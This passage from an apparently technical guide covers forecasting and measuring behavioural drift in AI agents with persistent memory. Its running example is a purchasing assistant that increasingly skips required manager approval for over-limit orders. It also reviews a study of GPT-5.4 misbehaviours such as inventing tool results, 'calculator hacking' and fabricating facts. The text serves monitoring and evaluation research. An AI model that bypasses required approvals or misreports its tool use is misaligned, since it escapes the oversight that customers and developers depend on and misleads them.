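| Exclusions | Test accounts, days when the ordering system is down, and customers who abolish the approval rule (from that date) |
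| Unlisted behaviours | No new kind of harmful action in 10% or more of instances by week 12 |
| Newer model from the same provider | 5.0% (2.5–9.0%) at week 12, from the maintenance runs |
| Memory wipes every four weeks | 4.3% (2.6–6.8%) in the seven days before the third wipe |

The forecast by use helps to explain a miss. If customers run only ten sessions a week, they reach 40 sessions by week 4, and the formula gives 3.6%. A measured rate of 3.6% would then mean that the developer misjudged how much people would use the assistant but that the laboratory curve held up. The spread forecast tests for jumps. If instances change in jumps, 37% should still be below 3% at week 4 because they have not yet jumped, whereas gradual drift would leave almost none that low.

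### Registry, hash or auditor

A date in the developer's own files is weak evidence to an outsider that the forecast has not changed since then. *BMMS* (2026), a study of whether language models comply with written policies, reports predictions that the researchers wrote into their analysis code before the runs. They call these "stated predictions" rather than a registration because no third party could verify that the record was unchanged.

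A public registry provides that check. Williams and colleagues used the Open Science Framework (OSF), which the non-profit Center for Open Science runs. Its help page *Registration and Preregistration FAQ’s* explains that an entry can stay private for up to four years, and that nobody can edit it or its attached files after submission. An entry therefore proves what the developer wrote and when. But most entries go through without outside review, so nobody checks whether the forecast is precise or whether the developer has already seen the outcome. The developer can also withdraw an entry, which according to *Withdraw a Registration* permanently removes the text but leaves the title and the contributors' names.

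Developers may have good reasons to keep the text private for a while. A forecast that explains how easy-going managers teach the assistant to skip approvals could help a dishonest employee, and managers who read it might become stricter and change the outcome. The developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the text instead, which is a short string that a standard program calculates from a file. Any change to the file produces a different string, so when the developer releases the text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is the original. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) used hashes for software vulnerabilities that the company wanted to keep secret until they were fixed.

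In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) published hashes of their forecasts of when financial bubbles would end. They kept the forecasts themselves secret to avoid problems of liability, ethics and speculation, and posted the hashes on a public preprint server, which supplied an independent date. Six months later they revealed every forecast, right or wrong, as they had promised. They judged that gold and Brazil's stock index had turned within the forecast windows. A bubble in European corporate bonds had ended just before the forecast, and the signals for cotton were ambiguous. Because they had not defined success, there is no way to tell whether they got two out of four right or did better.

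Some hash formulas are also unsafe. In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) published the hash of a prediction a year before the vote, then explained that they had prepared twelve documents naming twelve different winners, all with the same hash. They could do this because of a weakness in an old formula called MD5. Sornette and colleagues had also begun with MD5, and added the stronger SHA-2 four days later. A very short forecast can be guessed from its hash, even with a safe formula. If the file contains little more than "5.8%", anyone can hash every plausible figure until one matches, so the developer should add a long random string to the file before hashing it.

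Neither a registry nor a hash prevents a developer from filing several forecasts and revealing only one. Four files that predict 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%, each give or take half a point, cover every outcome from 2.5% to 6.5%. The developer can make this harder by announcing in advance a single place where all its forecasts will appear, and by putting every forecast for one agent in one file. The third round of the bubble project, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), used a single document to cover 27 suspected bubbles. A developer determined to cheat could still file other forecasts elsewhere.

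An outside auditor can ask how many forecasts exist, compare the launched agent with the tested one, and withhold the outcome data until the scoring date. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, argue that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation. Though they write about government policy, a developer with a product to launch has the same conflict of interest. But the public must trust the auditor, whom the developer probably pays. Publishing a hash of the text the auditor holds takes almost no effort and lets everyone confirm later that neither party changed the text.

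According to the Center for Open Science's *OSF is Changing*, the OSF still accepts registrations but stopped accepting new projects, its workspaces for files, on 16 November 2026. Existing projects become read-only after 19 February 2027. A developer therefore needs to store large supporting files, such as the probes and memory software, in another repository like Zenodo, and can put their hashes in the entry.

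### Amendments and changes of model

Suppose the developer finds in week 2 that the laboratory copy retrieved fewer notes per task than the launched assistant does, and a corrected run gives 7% for week 12. Under the OSF's guide *Introduction to Updating (Registrations)*, the developer would describe the change, the reason for it and its effect on the study. *Update your preregistration* describes a similar practice at PsychArchives, a psychology repository, which gives the new version its own date and keeps the old one on record. The developer should also state which outcome data the team had seen by then, in this case the first week's. OpenAI's April 2026 amendment, for example, came after GPT-5.4's launch but before the team looked at the outcomes.

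The original 5.8% forecast should keep its score, because the developer relied on the figures available at the time when deciding to launch. The 7% forecast gets a separate score, as one made ten weeks ahead with some real data. Separate scores matter more as the number of changes grows. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), an audit of how evaluation choices affect model rankings, logged 147 amendments and kept every negative result. That openness is admirable, but few readers will work through so many amendments to find out how the first plan fared.

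The developer can prepare for some changes with conditional forecasts, such as the sample entry's figure for a newer model. Defining the condition is the hard part. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) registered an analysis to run on a model that did not exist yet. They recommend criteria precise enough for a third party to decide whether any new release qualifies, and a rule for unexpected model families. Their registration covered mid-tier conversational models from four providers and excluded "mini" and "lite" versions.

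Their result is also a reason not to apply a forecast to a new model by default. Seven of their analysis set-ups produced a false finding with the previous model, but only one of those seven did so with the first eligible model released afterwards. Drift differs from biased analysis, but a drift curve measured on one model may transfer just as badly to another.

If no conditional forecast covers a change, the developer can declare the rest of the entry void. But a developer could abuse this rule by rewording one instruction in week 11 to cancel a forecast that was about to fail. The entry should therefore list the changes that void it, such as switching to another provider's model or adding new instructions about approvals, and commit the developer to publishing the measured rate even if the entry is voided.

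### When the forecast changes the outcome

A developer who sees a forecast of 5.8% may fix the problem before launch. If the rate then stays near 2%, the forecast looks wrong even though it led to the fix.

The developer can avoid this by registering a forecast for each course of action. For monthly memory wipes, the sample entry gives 4.3% in the seven days before the third wipe. It uses those days because the usual window, days 81–87, would mix orders from before and after the wipe. Another course of action is to have the ordering software block over-limit orders that lack approval. The log still records the attempts, so the developer can forecast those. The developer needs a separate compressed run for that forecast and can't reuse the 5.8%, because an assistant whose orders keep failing may write a note to ask first.

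A developer can test only the forecast for the policy it adopts. Luo and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. A developer who wipes the memories will learn whether the forecast of 4.3% was right, but not whether the forecast of 5.8% was.

The developer could fill this gap with a small untreated group, picking 40 of the 200 instances at random and leaving their memories alone. If the forecast is right, these instances will place about 225 unapproved orders over twelve weeks, compared with 96 if the rate stays at 2%. In week 12 alone, about 23 of their 400 over-limit orders would be unapproved, compared with 8 at the steady rate. A group this size is large enough to distinguish drift from no drift, but not to tell a rate of 5.8% from 5.1%.

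For office supplies, leaving a group untreated seems acceptable if the customers agree, a hard cap limits the size of each order and the developer pays for mistakes. The entry should include a stopping rule, such as wiping these memories in that group too if its rate passes 10% in any week. Leaving a group untreated would be wrong for an assistant that orders medicines, or wherever the developer can't reverse the harm, so there the developer has to act on a forecast that will never be scored.

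## Measuring the deployed agent and scoring the forecast

To score a drift forecast, the evaluator has to find out how the deployed agent behaves on the date the forecast is for. The evaluator can either copy the memory of live instances and give the copies the laboratory's probes, or grade a sample of the work the agent did for real customers.

### Probes and graded samples

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) used probes to study office assistants whose memory fills with ordinary work. After every 200 interactions, they gave the assistant the same 40 requests. They also gave each request to the same model without memory. They counted a violation as memory-induced if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content matched something in the assistant's memory. On two invented streams of work, memory designs that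 search widely through past interactions reached rates of about 30% to 50%. A design that favours recent exchanges often stayed between 10% and 20%.

The purchasing assistant's evaluator could do the same with copies of the week-12 memory stores, connected to a simulated ordering system so that the test places no real orders. The tasks and tools would then match the laboratory's, which makes the two sets of results easy to compare. Probes can also measure behaviours that rarely come up in real work.

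But the result depends on the choice of probes. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built their harder set from requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot, and they warn against treating its violation rates as estimates of those in service. Their count also leaves out requests where memory made the assistant safer, so a developer who forecasts a net change would have to subtract those. A probe set also can't include kinds of order nobody thought of before launch.

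Graded samples do include such orders, along with real managers and real suppliers, but real work has no answer key. The purchasing assistant's log records approvals, so a program can count most unapproved orders, but a wrong delivery address looks like any other address. When Zhu and colleagues gave agents tasks that depended on a remembered fact, most failed replies still looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing detail. A grader who sees only the finished work would miss many of these errors.

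It makes sense to measure the rate on both live orders and probes. If the rate is higher on live orders, real requests may have become riskier than those in the probe set. If it is higher on the probes, managers may be stopping orders before the agent can place them.

### What privacy rules hide

Both methods need customers' data, and a business may refuse to share its assistant's memory. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out ChatGPT Enterprise, so their results may not hold for business customers. One solution is to run the probes on the customer's own computers and take away only the counts. Deleting sensitive notes from a copy of the memory is riskier. Dabas and colleagues found that a small fraction of biased memories can have nearly the full effect on an agent's tool settings, so deleting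 a few notes could remove the drift.

A model can also read the logs in place of people. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses Claude to analyse millions of conversations and reports only aggregate patterns. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups use it to study about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the categories and percentages. If a question was badly worded, Claude could put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody could read the conversations to check. The groups first tried their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on real traffic.

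The tool also drops any category with too few conversations or accounts, according to Anthropic's description of the pilot. This protects individuals, but it could hide a dangerous habit that only three instances have picked up. A developer needs an exact count of the behaviour it forecast, even if that count is small.

A company that supplies only the model may be unable to follow an instance. Anthropic explains in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's software into sessions. It analysed single tool calls instead, which gives more weight to deployments that make many calls. Whoever operates the memory store is better placed to collect the outcome data.

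### Graders that change

If a language model grades the orders, a change in the grader can look like a change in the agent. For example, if the grader starts to flag 1% of properly approved orders, a true rate of 5% becomes a measured rate of 5.95%, which is closer to the forecast of 5.8%.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three open-weight models as graders of research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific assessment of each one. A developer can correct for a uniform shift, but not for scores that no longer distinguish good work from bad. The same Mistral model could still make that distinction on code reviews, so a developer has to test a grader on the kind of task it will grade.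 Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls are enough to identify the type of change.

A developer can't always keep using the old grader. During the research for *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, a provider cut off access to one of the model versions. A developer can avoid this by using an open-weight grader and storing a copy.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a check for graders that run continuously. The evaluator sets aside some human-labelled items, and the current grader keeps rescoring them. The items never change, so if their scores move, the grader must have changed. The check identified a silent switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test whenever a new score arrives, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed. This happens because each repetition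 adds another chance of a false alarm. Li's method limits the total risk of a false alarm however often the evaluator tests for a change. A forecast with three fixed checkpoints is less exposed to this problem, and rescoring the labelled items at each one may be enough.

Even a stable grader makes mistakes, and these matter more when the behaviour is rare:

measured rate = true rate × share of real cases caught + (1 − true rate) × share of good cases flagged

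The evaluator can estimate both shares from items that people have labelled, then solve for the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that applying one model's estimates to another model can distort the result. An agent may also write differently after twelve weeks than it did at launch, so people should label a fresh sample at each checkpoint.

### Instances that close or start again

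Suppose the launch covers 400 instances. By week 12, 80 of them skip approval on a quarter of their over-limit orders because nobody objected early on, and the other 320 always ask. The average skip rate across all 400 is 5%. If half of the 80 customers whose instances skip approval cancel before week 12, the average among the remaining 360 instances is only 2.8%.

Without any data on the 40 missing instances, the rate for all 400 could be anywhere from 2.5% to 12.5%. The sample entry's rule, which keeps the last full week of orders from each closed instance, narrows that range a lot but introduces a bias. An instance handles only about ten over-limit orders a week, and some customers will cancel after a week that was merely unlucky, so the last week can make an assistant look worse than it was. If the customer agrees, the evaluator can save the memory store when an instance closes and probe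 a copy of it.

Resets cause a similar problem, because customers are most likely to wipe the memory of an assistant that has misbehaved. An instance reset in week 8 has only about 80 sessions of experience by week 12, and the laboratory curve gives 4.5% for that amount of experience. The developer can score the calendar forecast on all instances, including those that were reset, and score the forecast by use on the sessions since each instance's last reset.

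### Separating drift from new requests

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also ran an email assistant on the mailbox of one employee at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. As the assistant worked through 1,867 messages from the two years before the collapse, its violations accumulated, and so did those of a version without memory. The emails had become more numerous and more sensitive, so the total would have risen even without drift.

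The way to separate the two is to give old and new memory states the same tasks. For the purchasing assistant, the evaluator could take requests from the first week and from week 12, and give both sets to copies with the launch memory and copies with the week-12 memory. The results might look like this:

| Unapproved orders | First-week requests | Week-12 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Launch memory | 2.0% | 2.8% |
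| Week-12 memory | 3.5% | 5.0% |

The live rate has risen by 3 percentage points. The new memory accounts for 1.5 of those points when measured on the first week's requests and 2.2 when measured on the week-12 requests. The developer should report both figures, which differ because the new memory does more harm on the week-12 requests. A forecast of 5.8% would seem accurate next to the live rate of 5%, even though drift explains only half to three quarters of the rise.

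Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, similarly divide a model's loss of accuracy into a part due to a different mix of cases and a part due to different outcomes in the same kinds of case. They can estimate the second part only for kinds of case that are common in both data sets. The purchasing assistant's evaluator is less limited, because it can restore the launch copy and give it requests that did not exist at launch. The comparison is unfair to the old copy only when a request relies on shared history. For example, someone who orders "the usual toner" in week 12 expects the assistant to know which one. The evaluator should add the missing facts to such requests or leave them out.

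Users also change how they supervise an agent. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, let it act without any manual approval about 20% of the time. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Part of the difference may be that people who reach 750 sessions were more trusting from the start. Either way, the log of an older deployment will contain more unsupervised actions even if the agent hasn't changed.

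### Scoring the forecast

Suppose the evaluator collects 25 over-limit orders from each of the 400 instances. At ten a week per instance, this takes two and a half weeks, which matters little around week 12 because the forecast curve is almost flat by then. If 500 of the 10,000 orders go out without approval, the measured rate is 5%, compared with a forecast of 5.8% and a no-change baseline of 2%.

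The simplest score is the symmetric multiplicative error, which Williams and colleagues use for most of their descriptions:

error = the larger of forecast/observed and observed/forecast

The forecast is off by a factor of 1.16 and the baseline by a factor of 2.5. This score suits rare behaviours, where a tenfold error can be a tiny fraction of a percentage point. It can't be calculated when the observed count is zero, so Williams and colleagues add half a case to the count and one to the total. With this adjustment, zero cases in 10,000 orders gives a rate of 0.005%.

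For formal tests they use the binomial negative log-likelihood, or log loss, which measures how surprising the outcome is if the forecast is right. With K unapproved orders out of N and a forecast rate p, the loss per order is

loss = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

Under the 5.8% forecast, each unapproved order adds −log 0.058, or about 2.85, to the total loss, and each approved order adds −log 0.942, or about 0.06. The average loss over the 500 unapproved and 9,500 approved orders is 0.1991, compared with 0.2148 for the baseline. A forecast of exactly 5% would have scored 0.1985, the lowest possible loss for a single rate.

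The difference between 0.1991 and 0.2148 seems small because most of the loss is unavoidable. Even someone who knows the exact rate can't tell which orders will go wrong. It is more informative to ask how much of the avoidable loss the forecast removed:

improvement = (baseline loss − forecast loss) / (baseline loss − lowest possible loss)

Here that is 0.0157 / 0.0163, so the forecast closed about 96% of the gap.

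The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, with 1 for an unapproved order and 0 for an approved one:

Brier score = [K × (1 − p)² + (N − K) × p²] / N

The table compares the scores for several predictions, including the staff's guess of 3% from the sample entry.

| Prediction | Multiplicative error | Log loss | Brier score | Share of log-loss gap closed |
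|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change, 2% | 2.5 | 0.2148 | 0.0484 | 0% |
| Staff's guess, 3% | 1.67 | 0.2043 | 0.0479 | 65% |
| Forecast, 5.8% | 1.16 | 0.1991 | 0.0476 | 96% |
| An overestimate, 8% | 1.6 | 0.2055 | 0.0484 | 57% |
| Exact rate, 5% | 1 | 0.1985 | 0.0475 | 100% |

Predictions of 2% and 8% have the same Brier score, because both are 3 points from the observed rate of 5%. Measured from the lowest possible loss, log loss penalises the 2% prediction more than twice as heavily as the 8% one, so it is the better choice when underestimating a harm is worse than overestimating it. The staff's guess is a tougher baseline than a prediction of no change. Measured against the staff's guess, the forecast closes 89% of the gap.

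Log loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that a forecaster scored by such a rule gets the best average score by reporting what they really believe.

Interval coverage is the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the outcome. About half of their 50% intervals should contain it, and about nine in ten of their 90% intervals. But coverage is not a proper score, because a forecaster could reach 90% coverage by predicting "0% to 100%" nine times and an absurd interval the tenth time. A single forecast is also very little evidence of a forecaster's coverage. The observed 5% falls inside both of the sample entry's week-12 intervals, but only just inside the narrower one, which starts at 4.9%.

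The interval score, which *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) recommends for forecasts given as intervals, fixes this by rewarding narrow intervals and penalising misses. For a 90% interval it is

interval score = width + 20 × distance by which the outcome falls outside

Lower scores are better. The sample entry's interval of 3.4% to 9.0% scores 5.6 points, all from its width. A narrower interval of 5.5% to 6.1% would have scored 0.6 + 20 × 0.5 = 10.6.

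### Why instances count for more than tasks

If the 10,000 orders were independent, the 95% interval around the observed 5% would run from about 4.6% to 5.4%. The forecast of 5.8% would lie outside it, so the developer would have to record a miss.

But orders from the same instance share a memory store, so each further order adds less new information. The design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, measures how much this matters:

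design effect = 1 + ρ × (n − 1)

Here n is the number of orders per instance and ρ is the correlation between orders from the same instance. With n = 25 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 5.8 (the match with the forecast is a coincidence). The 10,000 orders therefore carry as much information as about 1,700 independent orders (10,000 / 5.8). The 95% interval widens to between 4% and 6%, which includes the forecast and still excludes the 2% baseline.

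The 96% improvement is also less certain than it looks. The forecast closes only 58% of the gap if the true rate is 4%, but nearly all of it if the true rate is 6%.

Collecting more orders from the same instances barely helps:

| Instances | Orders from each | Total orders | Equivalent independent orders | 95% interval around 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 25 | 10,000 | 1,724 | 4.0–6.0% |
| 400 | 50 | 20,000 | 1,852 | 4.0–6.0% |
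| 800 | 25 | 20,000 | 3,448 | 4.3–5.7% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 5,556 | 4.4–5.6% |

However many orders they handle, 400 instances with this correlation are never worth more than 2,000 independent orders.

A correlation of 0.2 means that instances differ a great deal. The correlation would be roughly that high if 80 of 400 instances skipped approval on a quarter of their orders and the rest never did. If instances only jumped from 2% to 6%, as in the earlier example, the correlation at week 12 would be about 0.001 and the correction would hardly matter. The evaluator therefore has to estimate the correlation from the data. One way is to repeatedly draw whole instances at random, with replacement, and see how much the recalculated rate varies. The software library *evalci* (2026) does this. If several instances share a memory store, the evaluator should draw the whole group together.

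With few instances, even corrected intervals tend to be too narrow. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum. It reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a range that includes a pilot with 15 customers, tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%.

A forecast can also get the average right while being badly wrong about individual instances. If every instance had a 5% rate, about 111 of the 400 would show no unapproved orders among their 25. In the example with 80 careless assistants, at least 320 show none. The laboratory curve predicted that nearly all instances would be close to 6% by week 12, so the forecast scores 96% on the average but is wrong about most instances. A forecast of the spread, like the one in the sample entry, therefore needs its own score.

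### Finding the cause of a miss

Suppose the live rate in week 12 is 3%, with an interval narrow enough to rule out 5.8%. The developer can look for the cause by repeating parts of the laboratory work, changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | What to rerun | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong grader | Regrade laboratory and live orders with the old grader, the new one and people | The gap shrinks when the same grader scores both |
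| Unforeseen event | Plot the rate by calendar date and by age of instance, then stage the event in a new compressed run | Old and new instances change in the same week, and the run reproduces the change |
| Wrong clock | Read the laboratory curve at the number of sessions, consolidations or over-limit orders each instance really had | With one of these counts, heavy and light users fall on the same curve |
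| Wrong users | Repeat the compressed run with logged requests and the managers' real rates of approval and complaint | The laboratory rate falls towards 3% |
| Wrong tools | Give the same memory and requests to two copies, one with simulated tools and one with recorded real responses | The two copies behave differently |

Regrading takes the least effort, so it should come first. The check for events needs only the logs, provided that customers started on different dates. But some events leave little trace. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026), which covers months of real use of an agent with persistent memory, warns that such memory can go stale without a crash or an error message. If the job that saves the purchasing assistant's notes had stopped working in week 2, the drift would have stopped too, and the forecast would have looked too high. If the job sent a regular signal while it was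 running, a missing signal would reveal the failure.

The clock may explain only part of a forecast error. If customers ran half as many sessions as expected, the curve gives 5.1% for week 12, still far from 3%. Choosing among several counts after seeing the outcome also fits the forecast to that outcome, so the developer should choose the count using half of the customers and test it on the other half.

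If a forecast is too high, simulated users are a likely reason. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 language models playing the customer. The models gave uniformly positive feedback, while people expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to. An assistant that hears no complaints in the laboratory may learn to skip approvals faster than it would with real managers.

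To test the tools, the evaluator should keep the memory and the requests fixed, since otherwise a difference could come from any of the three. Williams and colleagues similarly reran GPT-5.4 on its own traffic to isolate the errors caused by their simulated environment.

Causes can also combine. For example, impatient managers may matter only when suppliers are slow to reply, in which case neither change alone moves the laboratory rate much. If rerunning the experiment with one change at a time leaves most of the gap unexplained, the developer should rerun it with all the changes together.

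If that fails too, the laboratory copy may have had different memory software from the launched agent. Zhu and colleagues locate memory faults by replacing one stage at a time. They first give the agent the relevant notes from its own store, which removes search errors. Then they give it the relevant passages from the original history, which also removes errors in what it wrote down. If the laboratory copy and a copy of the live agent start to behave alike after the first replacement, they differ in how they search their notes. If they do so only after the second, they differ in what they store.

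## The closest completed test: OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

In spring 2026 Williams and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, registered forecasts of how often GPT-5.4, a model for ChatGPT, would misbehave in each of 20 ways, then scored them against the rates measured in real conversations. The forecasts concern how a new model differs from the previous one, so they don't test drift. But the team amended its forecasts, found two errors in its baselines and got one rate wrong by a factor of 21, and someone forecasting drift could easily run into the same problems.

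### Replaying GPT-5.2's conversations

OpenAI made the forecasts by replaying conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2 and having GPT-5.4 write one new reply in each. The share of these replies that showed a given misbehaviour was the forecast of its rate after release. This method assumes that people will have much the same conversations with the new model as with the old one.

Eleven of the 20 behaviours are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, sexual content and help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involve misleading the user. For example, a model may invent a tool's results or claim to be working in the background when it isn't. In "calculator hacking", it does a sum with its web browser while behaving as if it had run a search. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply of each conversation, both in the replays and in real traffic, so the forecasts predict what this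 grader would flag.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, from days 7 to 21 after its launch, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team could also use the older conversations to "forecast" earlier launches in hindsight. The study excluded business customers' chats, conversations with file attachments, traffic from other companies' software and everything from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so the sample is mostly ordinary chat.

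### Three versions of the result

Williams and colleagues seem to have registered their first forecasts a day after GPT-5.4 launched. They registered them on 6 March 2026, which they describe as before the release, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, is dated 5 March. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*, also reported the release on 5 March. This hardly weakens the test, because the measurement window didn't open until 12 March.

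After the launch, the team made the replays more realistic, and on 20 April it registered new forecasts for the same behaviours and window, with the same scoring rule and statistical tests. The window had closed more than three weeks earlier, but the team reports that none of its members looked at the outcomes until 21 April. Outsiders cannot verify this, because the conversations were already on OpenAI's servers. The company's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), simply calls the forecasts "pre-registered".

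Once the team had seen the outcomes, it found two errors in the baselines. One was a mistake in the code that turned OpenAI's older safety tests into forecasts. The other was a typing error. The registration gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies, when it was really 267.7. Both errors had made the baselines look weaker than they were. The paper bases its conclusions on the corrected figures but also shows how the result changed:

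| Version | Behaviours forecast better than by GPT-5.2's old rates | p-value | Kinds of content forecast better than by the older tests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from a test that assumes the two methods are equally good, so each difference between their scores could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The team tried all 512 combinations of signs for the nine kinds of content and counted how many gave the forecasts an average advantage at least as large as the real one. There were 3 in April and 24 after the corrections. The p-value is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the team no longer calls the result confirmatory because it corrected the older tests' estimates after seeing the outcomes.

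The forecasts never had a statistically significant advantage over GPT-5.2's old rates. In April they were ahead on average, and after the corrections they were slightly behind. The typing error explains nearly all of that change. The observed rate of fabricated facts was 322 per 100,000, so a baseline of 74 was far too low and one of 268 was fairly close. A developer can reduce the risk of such an error by having a program calculate the baselines from stored counts and attaching both the counts and the baselines to the registration.

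Only the March forecasts existed around the time of the launch, and they did not clearly beat either baseline. The April forecasts, made with an improved method, were better but came too late to affect the decision to release GPT-5.4.

### How good the older tests were as a rival

OpenAI's older tests use difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. They measure how often a model fails on these prompts, which is far more often than it fails in ordinary use. To get a forecast from them, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each kind of content:

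log(rate in real use) = α × log(failure rate on difficult prompts) + β

OpenAI fitted a line with two parameters, α and β, to results from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used it to predict the violation rate for GPT-5.4. Three points are very few for estimating two parameters. GPT-5.4 passed every difficult prompt about non-violent crime, so the line predicted only 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and the forecast from the replay was 12.0.

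Non-violent crime, sexual content and extremism account for nearly all of the replay's net advantage in the final comparison. The comparison shows that replay estimates rates better than this way of converting the older tests, but part of the advantage comes from how fragile the conversion is. The older tests were built to find weaknesses, and they may still do that well.

### Predicting the direction of change

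The study's most favourable result is on predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across three launches, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, counting only the kinds of content that the older tests also cover. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those cases, and the older tests did so in 7.

In a forum post, Williams and colleagues present this as a result of their GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 changes occurred with GPT-5.4. The replays got all four right, and the older tests got two. The other nine are retrospective, so the team could have known the answers while developing the method. Three of the older tests' six misses concern extremism, where every model had passed all the prompts, so the tests predicted no change. Without extremism, the replays got 9 out of 10 right and the older tests got 7.

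The replays' advantage for GPT-5.4 disappears when smaller changes are included, since both methods predicted the direction of change correctly for seven of the nine kinds of content. The replays were wrong about harassment and sexual content, which both rose slightly, while the older tests were wrong about extremism and violent crime, which changed more. A developer would probably prefer the replays' mistakes, but nine cases are too few to say much about how often either method will be right in future.

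The estimates OpenAI published on launch day did worse. OpenAI listed hate at about 20 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, down from 27 for GPT-5.2. In the later study, the rate rose from 18 for GPT-5.2 to 39 for GPT-5.4. The launch-day figures got the direction right for only one of the four large changes, extremism. The card and the study give different rates even for GPT-5.2, so the measurement must have changed in some way. The card also appears to compare replayed GPT-5.4 conversations with real GPT-5.2 ones. If so, any error in the replay would look like a difference between the models. The study's directional forecasts avoid this problem by comparing replays of both models.

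### Predicting the rates

The table gives some of the final figures for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helps with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encourages emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
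| Fabricates facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for invented tool results is impressive because the replays showed that this behaviour would become about three times as common, which nobody could have learned from GPT-5.2's record. The forecast for calculator hacking was a serious failure, since it implied that the behaviour would almost vanish and its rate instead tripled. In 700,000 replies, the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 would mean about 12 cases, while the observed rate of 35.2 would mean about 246. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

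Across 60 pairs of forecast and outcome from three launches, forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, GPT-5.2's old rates correlated with the outcomes almost as well as the forecasts did (0.87 against 0.88). OpenAI reports that all its forecasts together were off by a median factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the median factor was about 1.5 for both the forecasts and the old rates.

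The replays do better where rates changed a lot. Eleven of GPT-5.4's 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the replay forecast was closer than the old rate for eight of them. Among the nine that changed less, it was closer for only three. OpenAI argues that large changes matter most for a launch decision, which is reasonable. But selecting cases with large changes puts the old rate at a disadvantage, because it must be off by a factor of at least 1.5 in every one. A developer also can't tell before launch which rates will change that much.

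A rule for when to trust the replay over the old rate would help. For example, the developer could register that it will use the replay's figure if two replays, one with each model, differ by more than chance would explain, and the old rate otherwise. This new method would need its own test on a later launch.

A few common behaviours largely decide the overall comparison with the old rates, because log loss gives more weight to an error in a rate of 300 per 100,000 than to an error by the same factor in a rate of 3 per 100,000. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking count most heavily against the forecasts, and invented tool results count almost as heavily in their favour. The eleven kinds of disallowed content nearly cancel each other out. Without fabricated facts, the forecasts would have beaten the old rates on average. However, OpenAI suspects in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) that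 removing personal details from conversations leads the grader to report fabrications that aren't there.

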